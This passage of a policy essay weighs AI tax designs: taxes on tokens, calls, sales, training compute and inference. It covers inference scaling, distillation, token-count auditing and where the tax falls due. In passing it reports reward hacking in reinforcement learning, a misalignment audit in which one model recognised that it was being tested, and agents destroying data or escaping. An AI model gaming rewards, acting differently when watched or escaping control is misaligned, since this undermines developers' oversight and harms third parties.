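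- A token tax falls on productive and wasteful use alike, and the cost spreads to everything that businesses make with AI.
- A tax on true windfall profits leaves AI use unchanged, but such profits are hard to capture and any real revenue may be years away.

The conflict is clearest with the windfall tax. Economists like it because it doesn't change what companies do, but a risk tax is only useful if it does. Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income in general more effectively. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Tax Foundation analysts also favour taxing profits. Both may be right about revenue, but a general profits tax gives a company no particular reason to choose a safer agent over a riskier one.

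How much risk a 3% charge would remove as a by-product depends on how strongly customers respond to price. The trend reported in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) fits a strong response, although better models could also explain it. If each 1% rise in price cuts use by about 1.5%, a 3% charge would cut use by a little over 4%. If use were doubling every year, ordinary growth would make that up in about three weeks. The tax would add 43 cents to the price of the example job, which the latest price cut on Fable lowered by $3.60.

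In the three-system example, a tax on sales would reach the chatbot and the agent service, which together cause $500m of expected harm. If harm fell in line with use, a drop in use of just over 4% would remove about $22m of that harm, or 2% of the total for all three systems. With Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for businesses, the tax would remove about $4m. Both estimates are probably too high, because they assume that dangerous use falls as much as harmless use. The customers who leave over a 3% price rise are those who barely wanted the service, and they are unlikely to include people planning an attack.

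Some of the lost use would also move elsewhere. If Luckey is right about foreign models, the treasury loses the revenue while the danger continues under another government's rules, or under none. Economic Forces predicts that a US compute tax would push training runs to places like Canada or the Gulf states. A model trained there can still be stolen or escape.

Gordon and Patel somewhat overstate the conflict between raising revenue and reducing AI use, because a much higher tax would do more of both. On the same assumption about demand, a 59% tax would halve AI use and raise about ten times as much money as the 3% tax. Until the tax reached 200% of the price, each increase would raise more revenue and reduce use further.

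But the tax would reduce useful and dangerous AI use alike. It would eliminate half of AI translation, tutoring and medical research and at most half of the dangerous use it reaches, while the in-house research model would be unaffected. A government that believed all AI uses were dangerous might accept that. If the danger is concentrated in a few uses, a charge on those uses could reduce it by the same amount with far less loss of useful AI, though it would also raise far less money.

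### Paying for oversight

A government might also want a charge simply to pay for inspectors and testing. This goal places far fewer demands on the tax base than either of the others. The charge has to raise money reliably, but not much of it, so the base can be fairly narrow. The base also doesn't have to track harm closely, because the rate is too low to change anyone's behaviour much.

Suppose an AI safety regulator costs $200m a year. A tax of one cent per million tokens would cover that on the 20 quadrillion tokens implied by Cuban's forecast. It would add about 6% to the price of the Luna job and less than 0.1% to the Fable job. Charging ten large developers $20m each would raise the same amount without anyone having to count tokens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates.

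Casar's article mentions the Universal Service Fund, a useful model for setting the rate. US telephone providers pay into the fund to subsidise service for poorer households, and officials adjust the fee every quarter to raise the amount the fund needs. An oversight fee could work the same way, dividing the regulator's budget among the companies it supervises.

Funding the regulator from a risk tax would be a mistake. If a charge on tokens drove customers to unmonitored models, the regulator's income would fall just as its job got harder.

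## Training compute as the base, and the shift of capability to inference

A government can charge an oversight fee on almost anything, but it has to base a risk tax on something that rises with the danger. The case for taxing training compute rests on four claims. Dangerous abilities come from large training runs. Nobody can misuse a model or lose control of it until it has been trained. Few companies train large models, so there are few taxpayers. The tax also falls due before the model can do any harm.

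All four claims are partly true. To test them, suppose the tax is $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The tax is then $1 million on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, $100 million on one trained with 10^26, and $1 billion on one trained with 10^27.

### Four claims and their weak points

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that plans for frontier AI laws in the US, the EU, the UK and China largely assumed that more pre-training was the way to more advanced AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still defends something close to this. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The objection is that developers can now get much more out of a finished model by running it for longer, and that they need far fewer operations than before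 to train a model of a given strength.

Because a model must be trained before anyone can use it, a tax on training can stop a dangerous model from being built, which a tax on use cannot do directly. But the developer pays the tax only once per model. The $100 million bill is the same whether the model goes on to answer a thousand questions or a trillion, so once training ends, the tax gives nobody a reason to use the model more carefully. It also does nothing about models that already exist.

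The number of taxpayers depends on the amount of compute at which the tax starts. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in November 2026 that a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. His objection is weaker against a tax than against legal duties, which can cost a small firm as much as a large one. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the developer of a 10^25 FLOP model would owe $10 million, a hundredth of the tax on a 10^27 FLOP model. A lower threshold would still give the tax office more companies to audit.

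A tax on training compute is paid early, which is useful because a company that causes a catastrophe may not have the money to pay for it afterwards. But the tax office has to send the bill before anyone knows how customers will run the model. Caparelli Piochi similarly argues in *The Inference Gap* that a safety test with a fixed amount of inference compute cannot show what the model will do when a customer later gives it more.

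### How more running makes a model more capable

The simplest kind of inference scaling is longer reasoning. Before answering, the model generates a chain of thought, and each token it generates becomes input for the ones that follow. This lets it split a problem into steps, detect a mistake and start again. Each tenfold increase in reasoning typically raises scores by about the same number of points, so steady progress requires exponentially more tokens.

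Another method is to make many attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts 18% of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts 87% of the time. Somebody then has to pick out the right answer, which is easy if the answer is a computer program that can be tested and much harder if it is an essay. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to help most where people can check the solution objectively, as in some mathematics and programming. The results of some kinds of misuse can also be checked, since a hacker can usually tell whether an attack worked.

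Agents combine both methods during a long run. Caparelli Piochi describes a hypothetical cybersecurity agent whose model was trained with less compute than the regulatory threshold. In a single call with a standard budget, the model scores below the level that testers consider dangerous. With a web browser and a place to run code, the agent can look for weak points, try attacks, read about newly disclosed flaws and try again. One task may take hundreds of calls.

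### A thousandfold error in the tax

Ord's main example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. At the rate above, its developer would owe $1 million in tax for abilities that would cost the developer of the larger model $1 billion in tax.

The example relies on an exchange rate between the two kinds of computing. Ord cites work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which suggests that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. This amounts to

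E = T × s^a

where T is the training compute, s is the factor by which inference increases, and E is the training compute that would give the same performance without the extra inference. The exponent a is about 0.5 at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 1 at the high end. Ord's example needs a value of 0.75, near the middle. At the low end, the same model would only match one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The tax would then be too low by a factor of about 80, which is still a very large error.

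The formula can also be trusted only up to about a 10,000-fold increase in inference, because gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. But at least one model with modest training compute has performed very well. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Caparelli Piochi, or about a third of the EU's threshold. It matched the reported performance of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

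Nobody would use 10,000 times more inference on everything. Ord gives a rough formula for the lifetime computing cost of a model, leaving out post-training:

C ≈ N × D + d × N × I

For a model like GPT-4, Ord uses 10^12 parameters (N), 10^13 tokens of training data (D) and 1,000 tokens per answer (I). The running cost then exceeds the pre-training cost once people have asked about 10 billion questions (d). Ord understands that commercial frontier models usually pass that point, so making every answer 10,000 times longer would be ruinously expensive.

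Answering one question with 10 million tokens of reasoning would take a millionth of the compute used in pre-training. Caparelli Piochi says the inference compute used by agents can far exceed the compute used to train the underlying model. On Ord's figures, that can be true of all the tasks an agent service handles combined, but a single task would have to use trillions of tokens.

A tax on training would encourage the shift to inference. Suppose a developer can get the same improvement on hard problems from a larger training run, for an extra $900 million, or from longer reasoning at inference, for an extra $1.1 billion over the model's lifetime. Without a tax, the developer chooses the training run. If a $450 million tax raises the cost of that run to $1.35 billion, longer reasoning is cheaper. The model is then as capable on dangerous tasks as it would have been with the larger run, but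 the government collects nothing on the improvement.

### When the gain goes back into the weights

Developers also use inference during training, and here a training tax does better. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce the answers of another:

1. A model works on a large set of problems with a lot of inference compute, perhaps 100,000 tokens each.
2. The developer checks the answers and keeps the good ones.
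3. A second model, or the same one, trains on those answers until it can produce similar ones in, say, 1,000 tokens.

The improvement is then in the weights, and every later user gets it without paying for the long reasoning. A developer can repeat the cycle by using the improved model to generate better answers for the next round, which Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification.

The best-known success is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which began with no knowledge of the board game Go. It played against itself, searching through possible moves with thousands of calls to its neural network, and then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days and 29 million games, its rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. Training had put enough skill into the weights that the final network scored 3,055, the level of a professional player, even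 with the search switched off. Using inference to search during play added more than 2,000 points.

As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory make this cycle work for language models and was unsure whether it would. Simpler versions were already in use; for example, OpenAI reportedly may have trained its o3 model partly on data from many runs of o1.

The EU's AI Act counts inference during training as training compute, and a tax could do the same. But this may raise the count very little. On Ord's rough figures, a million problems at 100,000 tokens each would add only 1% to the pre-training total, or about $100,000 in tax. If the distilled model can then do in 1,000 tokens what used to take 100,000, the developer pays almost no tax on a very large improvement.

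The problem is worse when the two models belong to different companies. Caparelli Piochi points out that a small model can inherit a large one's abilities while its own training stays below the threshold, and suggests that developers disclose where their training data came from. Even with that information, a tax office would have to decide whether to add the large model's training compute to the small model's bill. Adding it would tax the same run twice, but leaving it out would let the second company create another capable set of weights, which somebody could steal or publish, while paying very little tax.

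### How much of the progress came from inference

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated two effects of the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. This training may improve a model's answers at a given length of reasoning, and it teaches the model to use much longer reasoning well.

Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. The older model scored below that line. He credited the gap at the same number of tokens to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

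| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning on the first benchmark used up to 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier put the share from longer reasoning at only about half. They measured the effect of training by switching Sonnet 3.7's reasoning off, but its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Some of the gain they credited to training therefore came from extra inference, and Ord's correction seems right to that extent.

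His estimate covers one pair of models from one company, and two of the three benchmarks are mathematics, where inference scaling works especially well. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous ability. The percentages are also weaker evidence about the importance of training than they appear, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Sonnet 3.7 learned to do that in training. The extra tokens account for the spending, but they would be of little use without that training.

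The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 results point the same way for agents, whose performance grows with the number of tokens they may use.

Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 cover more models. Kaplan compared pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, with scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Lower loss is better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, gives these numbers for four OpenAI models:

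| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three are almost identical as raw models but 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 is the best raw model of the four, yet it scores well below o3. A charge based on pre-training would probably have been higher for GPT-4.5 than for o3. Across three successive versions, Claude Sonnet's score also rose from 130 to 140.5 while its loss stayed at 0.279.

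These comparisons can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, since the newer models had more of both. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also notes that the two companies measure loss on different data and that Anthropic tested the models in different configurations. Neither difference affects the main point much, because the large gaps are between models from the same company.

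### Frontier models from smaller runs

Training compute would be a poor measure of ability even without inference scaling, because training methods keep improving. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes post-training, so reinforcement learning is counted.

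*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The tax on it would fall from $100 million to $17 million and then $2.8 million, even though its capabilities would be the same. A government could raise the rate sixfold every year to compensate, but a developer still using last year's methods would then pay six times as much for a model no more dangerous than its last one.

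In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" in Anthropic's statement leaves room for its strongest models to have used more than 10^26. He guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable 5. If this outsider's estimate is right, the strongest models still require unusually large runs. But according to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research.

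Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, and much of this use falls outside the run that produces the final model. An annual tax on a company's total development compute could cover all of it.

That requires a rule about what counts as development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write one for a proposed limit on computing power. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that makes AI more capable. They would exempt narrow safety research but accept that dropping the exemption could make the rule easier to apply. Without the exemption, a tax would also fall on that research.

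### What supporters of a training tax can say

Ord says that current methods of inference scaling often reach a point beyond which extra computing doesn't help. A model that misunderstands a problem in the same way every time, for example, won't solve it in a thousand attempts. But that point can differ between models. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing on a task as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

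Large models benefit from extra inference too. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 10^27 both use 10,000 times more inference, the larger one stays ahead. Ord therefore thinks regulators should not abandon compute thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be ones that use a lot of compute. This supports using training compute as a filter more than as a tax base, because a model skilled enough to help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even when better models exist.

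Ord also mentions the compromise of keeping the 10^26 threshold for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. A tax could similarly apply a higher rate per operation to those models. But nearly all leading models now reason at length, so the higher rate would soon become the norm.

The strongest new evidence for the supporters' view is that progress in pre-training has sped up again. Ord's argument began from reports that it had stalled. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the prediction error of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data to confirm that pre-training still works.

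The data clearly show that training still matters, and Ord's premise looks out of date. They are much weaker support for counting FLOP, because lower loss can come from better methods as well as from more operations. 机器之心 reports that METR, the evaluation organisation that published the analysis, found no comparable acceleration in a broad capability index.

There is also a good reason not to tax pre-training alone. Kaplan warns that a limit on it would push developers towards smaller raw models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and a tax could do the same. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores at the expense of what its developers want. An automated audit scored four Claude models that went through post-training together for misalignment, with lower scores being better. The smallest,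 Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have made its score look better than it should.

Counting every training operation, whatever its purpose, would remove the special incentive to switch, but it would not make the tax higher for more misaligned models. If the audit is right, the largest of the four models was the best behaved, yet it would presumably be taxed the most.

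### Which risks have moved to deployment

With inference scaling, part of the danger of misuse now arises when a model is used. An attacker with only a few hard problems to solve can use an enormous amount of reasoning on each, and Ord points out that this increases the number of models good enough to help with something like a chemical weapon. A training tax could still act as a gate for these models, but it would have to cover models trained with far less compute than those at the frontier, and would then apply to many developers whose models are mostly harmless.

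Large-scale misuse becomes more expensive when capability depends on inference. If a model needs 100 times more inference to do a job, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Somebody who steals the weights to run a huge number of scams would still have to pay for all that computing, so the weights are worth less to them than those of an equally capable model that needs less inference.

Loss-of-control risk also depends on both inference and training. How far an agent gets with a long, difficult plan depends partly on how many tokens it can use, and an escaped model that needs a lot of inference needs access to many chips. But whether a model tries to escape depends largely on what it learned in training, and both theft and escape become possible as soon as the weights exist.

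Distillation can move dangerous capability from inference back into the weights. If a developer trains a model to give quickly the answers that used to take long reasoning, everyone who holds the new weights gains an ability that only heavy users could afford before. A tax on inference would then collect less from each of them for the same dangerous answer.

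## Inference volume as the base

A government that wants to tax inference has to decide what to count. It could tax operations (counted in FLOP, as for training), tokens, calls or customer spending. A call is a single request to a model and can contain a ten-word question or a whole book.

Suppose a travel agency wants an agent to fix a fault in its booking software, and either of two models can do it. The large model has 200 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token) and finds the fault quickly, while the small one has 20 billion and needs many more attempts. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that estimates the computation at roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, plus a term that matters mainly for long texts and is left out here. At each rate in the table, the large model's tax is 10 cents.

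| Unit | Large model | Small model | Rate | Tax on large model | Tax on small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | $5 per 10^18 | $0.10 | $0.08 |
| Tokens | 50,000 | 400,000 | $2 per million | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| Calls | 5 | 25 | 2 cents each | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Money spent | $0.50 | $0.20 | 20% | $0.10 | $0.04 |

The agency gets the same repair from either model, but the tax on the small model ranges from 4 to 80 cents depending on what is taxed. The small model is cheaper before tax and stays cheaper under a tax on operations or spending. A token tax raises its total cost to $1.00, compared with $0.60 for the large model, so the agency would switch to the large one. A tax on calls also makes the large model cheaper, but by a smaller margin. If larger models are more dangerous, these two taxes encourage the agency to use the more dangerous model.

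### Charging per call

Brian Slesinsky proposed a small tax on API calls for safety reasons. A chatbot does nothing between messages, so its user can take as long as necessary to think about the next step, and can close the chat. An agent that calls a model in a loop doesn't give people this pause. Slesinsky wanted the tax to discourage people from running these loops and from letting models "think" while idle.

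In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that customers would make fewer, larger calls. In the example above, the small model's developer could run all 25 steps on its own servers and sell them as one call, cutting the tax from 50 cents to 2 cents for the same work. The customer's software would then lose 24 chances to check the agent's work, so the tax would weaken the supervision that Slesinsky wanted to protect. Mowshowitz added that a fixed tax per call encourages developers to train the most powerful model possible, because each call has to be worth more than the tax. These objections are enough to rule out calls as a base.

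His wider objection applies to every tax on use. He argued that most calls bring a small benefit and carry very little risk, while the greatest danger comes from training ever larger models, which a usage tax does not cover. He would tax training runs, at a rate that rises faster than their size. If a government also taxed use, he would make that tax proportional to computing power.

Mowshowitz's argument was stronger before inference scaling shifted some of the danger from training to use. It still seems right for ordinary chat. He also doubted that a moderate tax would deter anyone from running a risky automated process, because API fees are rarely its main cost.

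### Why a token is not a standard unit

Different models use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Aun and colleagues ran the same 1,012 sentences in 18 languages through 16 tokenisers. The highest token count was 1.22 times the lowest for English and more than five times the lowest for Tamil and Khmer.

Under a tax per token, the amount due on a text would depend on its language and the model's tokeniser. Meta's Llama 3 tokeniser needed 7.65 times as many tokens for Tamil as for the same sentences in English, while Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser needed 1.47 times as many. At $2 per million tokens, a text that takes a million tokens in English would be taxed $2, but its Tamil version would be taxed $15.30 with Llama 3 and $2.94 with Gemma 3, although it is no more dangerous. The gap between tokenisers was much smaller for computer code, never more than 21% across 24 programming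 languages.

Irwin and colleagues would handle this with separate tax rates for different model families and languages. They worry less about tokenisers, because a tax would encourage developers to split text more efficiently and so save energy. This is a loophole in a risk tax, because a developer can redesign its tokeniser to use bigger pieces and pay less tax for the same output. Charlottesville's households did something similar when they squashed the same rubbish into fewer bags.

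Token counts are also a poor measure of what a model costs to run. To write each token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory, and one reading serves every request it is handling at that moment. Aun and colleagues calculated that on one graphics card, an output token costs 22.5 times less when 70 requests share the card than when one request has it alone. They also proved that no meter can give each request a charge that is additive across requests, independent of the chip's other work, and exactly equal to the true cost.

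That is a problem for sellers and would also be one for a tax on chip time. It matters much less to a risk tax on tokens or operations, because a dangerous answer is no safer when 69 other users share the chip.

Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem. Customers usually don't see a model's full chain of thought. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, returned a short summary while the customer paid for the full text. In such cases the bill depends mostly on tokens that only the seller can count.

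### How a seller could cheat, and how to catch it

Irwin and colleagues imagine a company that overcharges its customers while under-reporting tokens to the tax office. It could leave out hidden reasoning tokens, claim that a cheaper model did the work, or recount the visible text as fewer tokens. Recounting is possible because the same words can often be split in more than one way. "Morocco" could be one token or three. This last method probably saves little tax, since models already tend to write in fairly large tokens.

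The proposed solution is a three-stage audit. The company that rents out the chips would act as the go-between and move to the next stage whenever one failed.

Auditing would start with black-box checks, in which the auditor sees a model's inputs and outputs but not how it works. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and roughly what for. Irwin and colleagues propose requiring them to log tokens too, so that the tax office could compare the log with the developer's tax return.

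Such a check is only as reliable as its evidence. Hoque and colleagues attacked three published methods for auditing token counts and got false counts past all of them, because the auditor relied on material that the seller had supplied or could influence. In the worst case, a seller could inflate its count of hidden reasoning tokens by 1,469% on average without detection. The study covered sellers who report too many tokens, whereas a seller evading the tax would report too few. But shortening the record of the reasoning given to the auditor is probably no harder than padding it.

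The go-between may not be independent either. Google, for example, runs its own models on its own cloud. Irwin and colleagues say the same duties would apply to a company that fills both roles, but no outsider would have a log to compare with its tax return.

If the black-box check failed, the tax office would instead assume the average number of tokens per run for that type of model and language, an approach that Irwin and colleagues borrow from resource-rich states such as Norway. This norm would limit how much an ordinary chatbot company could hide, but it would undercharge operators of long-running agents because it in effect taxes the number of runs, whatever their length. Suppose the norm is 3,000 tokens per run and a firm's agents actually use 300,000. For a million runs at $2 per million tokens, the firm would pay $6,000 instead of $600,000, which would give it an incentive to fail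 the check.

The last stage is a full-access, or white-box, audit, in which the law makes the company show outside auditors how it generated the output. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed one that works like this:

1. The auditor sends the model a question and receives an answer with a token count.
2. Using the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, the auditor estimates how many tokens that answer should have taken.
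3. The auditor repeats this with new questions and adds up the evidence until the gap is too large to be chance.

In experiments, the auditor caught dishonest sellers within about 70 answers, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. But the test looks for counts that are too high, so a tax office would have to adapt it to look for counts that are too low. Hoque and colleagues also later found a way to over-report by about 51% without triggering the test.

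Irwin and colleagues treat full access as a last resort because companies guard their trade secrets. But they concede that it would be necessary today, because nobody has solved the technical problems of the other two stages. Hoque and colleagues think a reliable count needs evidence that the seller doesn't control, such as a signed record from secure hardware or a third party's rerun of the same job.

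In the meantime, the tax office could compare a company's tax filings with its customers' invoices. If the company overstated usage to customers and understated it to the tax office, the two records would contradict each other. *Today, the token economy is emerging* (Hale, 2026) reports that AI companies are moving towards charging by use, so more of these invoices should exist. Free chatbots produce no invoices, though, and invoices for flat monthly subscriptions don't record tokens.

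Much of this machinery may be unnecessary for the tax that Irwin and colleagues define, which is a percentage of what a company bills for tokens. At a 10% rate, a company that bills $1 owes 10 cents. An auditor could check that mostly from sales records, as with any sales tax. Reliable token counts matter much more for a fixed charge per token.

### Tokens against FLOP

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations (FLOP), and they argue for this mainly with an example. A model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then improves the software so that those tokens take half as many operations. The code replaces as much human work as before, but a FLOP tax would fall by half while a token tax would stay the same. They add that a token tax can have different rates for different models. They accept that FLOP may be easier to audit, and they would welcome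 a mixture of the two.

The example doesn't quite fit the proposed tax, which is a percentage of the price. If the developer passes on the saving by halving its price, the tax halves too. Only a fixed charge per token would stay the same.

Part of the argument still holds when the tax is meant to price risk. If the 1,000 tokens are a computer virus, the harm doesn't depend on how many operations it took to write them, so a tax on operations, which falls with every gain in efficiency, is poorly suited to the purpose. A tax on tokens would be less affected by such gains, though a better model might write the same virus in 300 tokens.

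The rest of the argument holds only if the aim is to tax displaced labour. A thousand tokens of working website code replace about the same amount of labour whichever model writes them, but the danger of a model's output depends heavily on what the model can do. A model that can find unknown flaws in a power company's software is more dangerous than one that can only translate menus, yet a uniform token charge taxes both at the same rate.

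Counting operations at least gives some weight to model size, because the 200-billion-parameter model in the example above performs ten times as many per token as the small one. That weight is crude, and it shrinks as developers get the same ability from smaller models. Operations are therefore probably the better unit for comparing models at any one time, while tokens are more reliable over the years. A government that taxed tokens could set separate rates to correct for the difference between models, but it would have to base them on danger, whereas Irwin and colleagues would base theirs on tokenisers and languages.

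With either unit, a customer who runs a model 100 times longer pays about 100 times as much tax, which is not true of a tax on training.

### Which dangers grow with use

Inference volume is a sensible tax base for risks that arise each time a model runs. Accidents are the clearest case. If an agent destroys a third party's data once in every ten million runs, a billion runs will cause about 100 such accidents, and two billion will cause about 200. A risk tax should exclude the many mistakes that hurt only the paying customer.

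The number of unsupervised agent runs plausibly matters for loss of control as well, since each run is another chance for an agent to do something its operator didn't intend. Token counts track this risk only loosely, because summarising a long court case can take far more tokens than emptying a bank account.

A third danger comes from the total amount of AI labour. The more agents a company runs at once, the less attention its staff can give to each, and the more damage a flaw shared by all the copies does. Irwin and colleagues describe a slower version of this danger, which they call gradual disempowerment. If AI did nearly all the work in an economy, a government would no longer depend on its citizens' labour and might stop responding to their needs. Total volume is relevant here, but a tax office would struggle to find the right rate, because the harm from one more token could be close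 to zero for years and then rise steeply.

Other dangers hardly depend on inference volume. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, however many tokens the model has processed. Harm from deliberate misuse isn't closely tied to volume either, since a few queries may cause most of it.

Nobody appears to have published a rate of serious incidents per token, call or agent run, so none of these relationships has been quantified. Part of the difficulty, Faivre and Cen explain, is that it is hard to trace the harm from false information to particular outputs and to forecast which abilities attackers will exploit. Developers have the token counts but lack a consistent count of incidents to divide by them.

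### Volumes and prices

Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that its models were processing seven billion tokens a minute for customers who used its API directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the figure was nearly 32 billion a year later, which is about 46 trillion a day.

Google's own products add a great deal to this volume. In May 2026 the company was processing a total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or more than 100 trillion a day, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to ETtoday's *Google I/O 2026正式開場 Gemini月活破9億、Docs Live今夏登場* (2026). Gemini 4 Neon alone passed 100 trillion API tokens less than three weeks after its launch in November, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026).

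Aun and colleagues note that China's National Data Administration put the country's use at more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, compared with about 100 billion in early 2024. Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, reports an estimate of five billion tokens a second worldwide, or 432 trillion a day, and a forecast of 317 billion a second by 2030. These totals mix tokens from different tokenisers, so they are only rough guides.

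The forecast implies about 63 times as much use in 2030 as now. A fixed charge per token set correctly today would still be correct then only if the harm from use also grew about 63-fold. Better safeguards could make harm grow much less, and agents with more power could make it grow more. A government would have to keep revising the rate without incident data to guide it.

Token prices have been falling, at least at the top of the market, where Anthropic charges a fifth less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. As prices fall, a fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price. If a million tokens cost $10 today and the price halves every year, a tax of 50 cents per million rises from 5% of the price to 10% after one year.

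| Years from now | Price before tax | Fixed charge as a share of price | What a 5% tax would collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 5% | 50 cents |
| 1 | $5.00 | 10% | 25 cents |
| 3 | $1.25 | 40% | 6 cents |
| 5 | $0.31 | 160% | 1.6 cents |

A rate that climbs from 5% to 160% may be correct for a risk tax, though it would be alarming in a tax meant to raise revenue with little disruption. If a million tokens cause 50 cents of expected harm to outsiders, they still cause that harm when the price falls, but the percentage tax then collects almost none of the 50 cents. The fixed charge wouldn't stop use from growing, though, since the full cost in this example, including the tax, still drops from $10.50 to 81 cents.

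The size of the taxed unit also matters. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed a charge of "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process, according to Bloomberg Government. He didn't name the fraction. If the unit is a token, a tenth of a cent comes to $1,000 per million tokens, 25 times what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output.

### Where the tax is due

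Suppose a design studio in Argentina pays an American company for a model that runs on servers in Ireland. Ireland could tax the computing, or Argentina could tax the purchase.

A tax on computing gives a company a reason to move its servers. If it moved them abroad, the risk would move too, perhaps to a place with fewer inspectors. Requests to a model can also cross borders instantly. In a simulation by Aun and colleagues, software that looked for the cheapest server before checking the law would have sent 48% of requests to a country where it was illegal to send them. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres' electricity or water could push computing abroad.

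Irwin and colleagues therefore want the tax to depend on where the customer is. The studio's bill is then the same wherever the servers are, and countries without their own AI developers still get some revenue. This is the better way to avoid that kind of leakage, but customers can also move on paper. The studio could buy the service through a subsidiary in a tax haven, and Mowshowitz imagines the Cayman Islands refusing to collect the tax and selling AI services to everyone else.

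Neither method sends the money to the people in danger. A criminal in one country can use servers in another to attack a hospital in a third. If an agent gets out of control, only the government of the country where the machine is located can switch it off, whichever country collected the tax. Ireland would therefore still need to know what was running on servers there.

A customer-based tax is also likely to annoy the countries that sell the most AI. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, many of which American companies provide. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, because a market the size of the EU is much harder to pressure than a single small state.

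## Misuse concentrated in a few queries

A tax on inference volume charges every query as if it were slightly dangerous. The dilution argument against this tax is that severe misuse comes from a tiny share of queries, so a uniform charge falls almost wholly on harmless use. The tax also does little to deter attackers, for whom success is worth far more than the tax.

### One query in a hundred, one in a million

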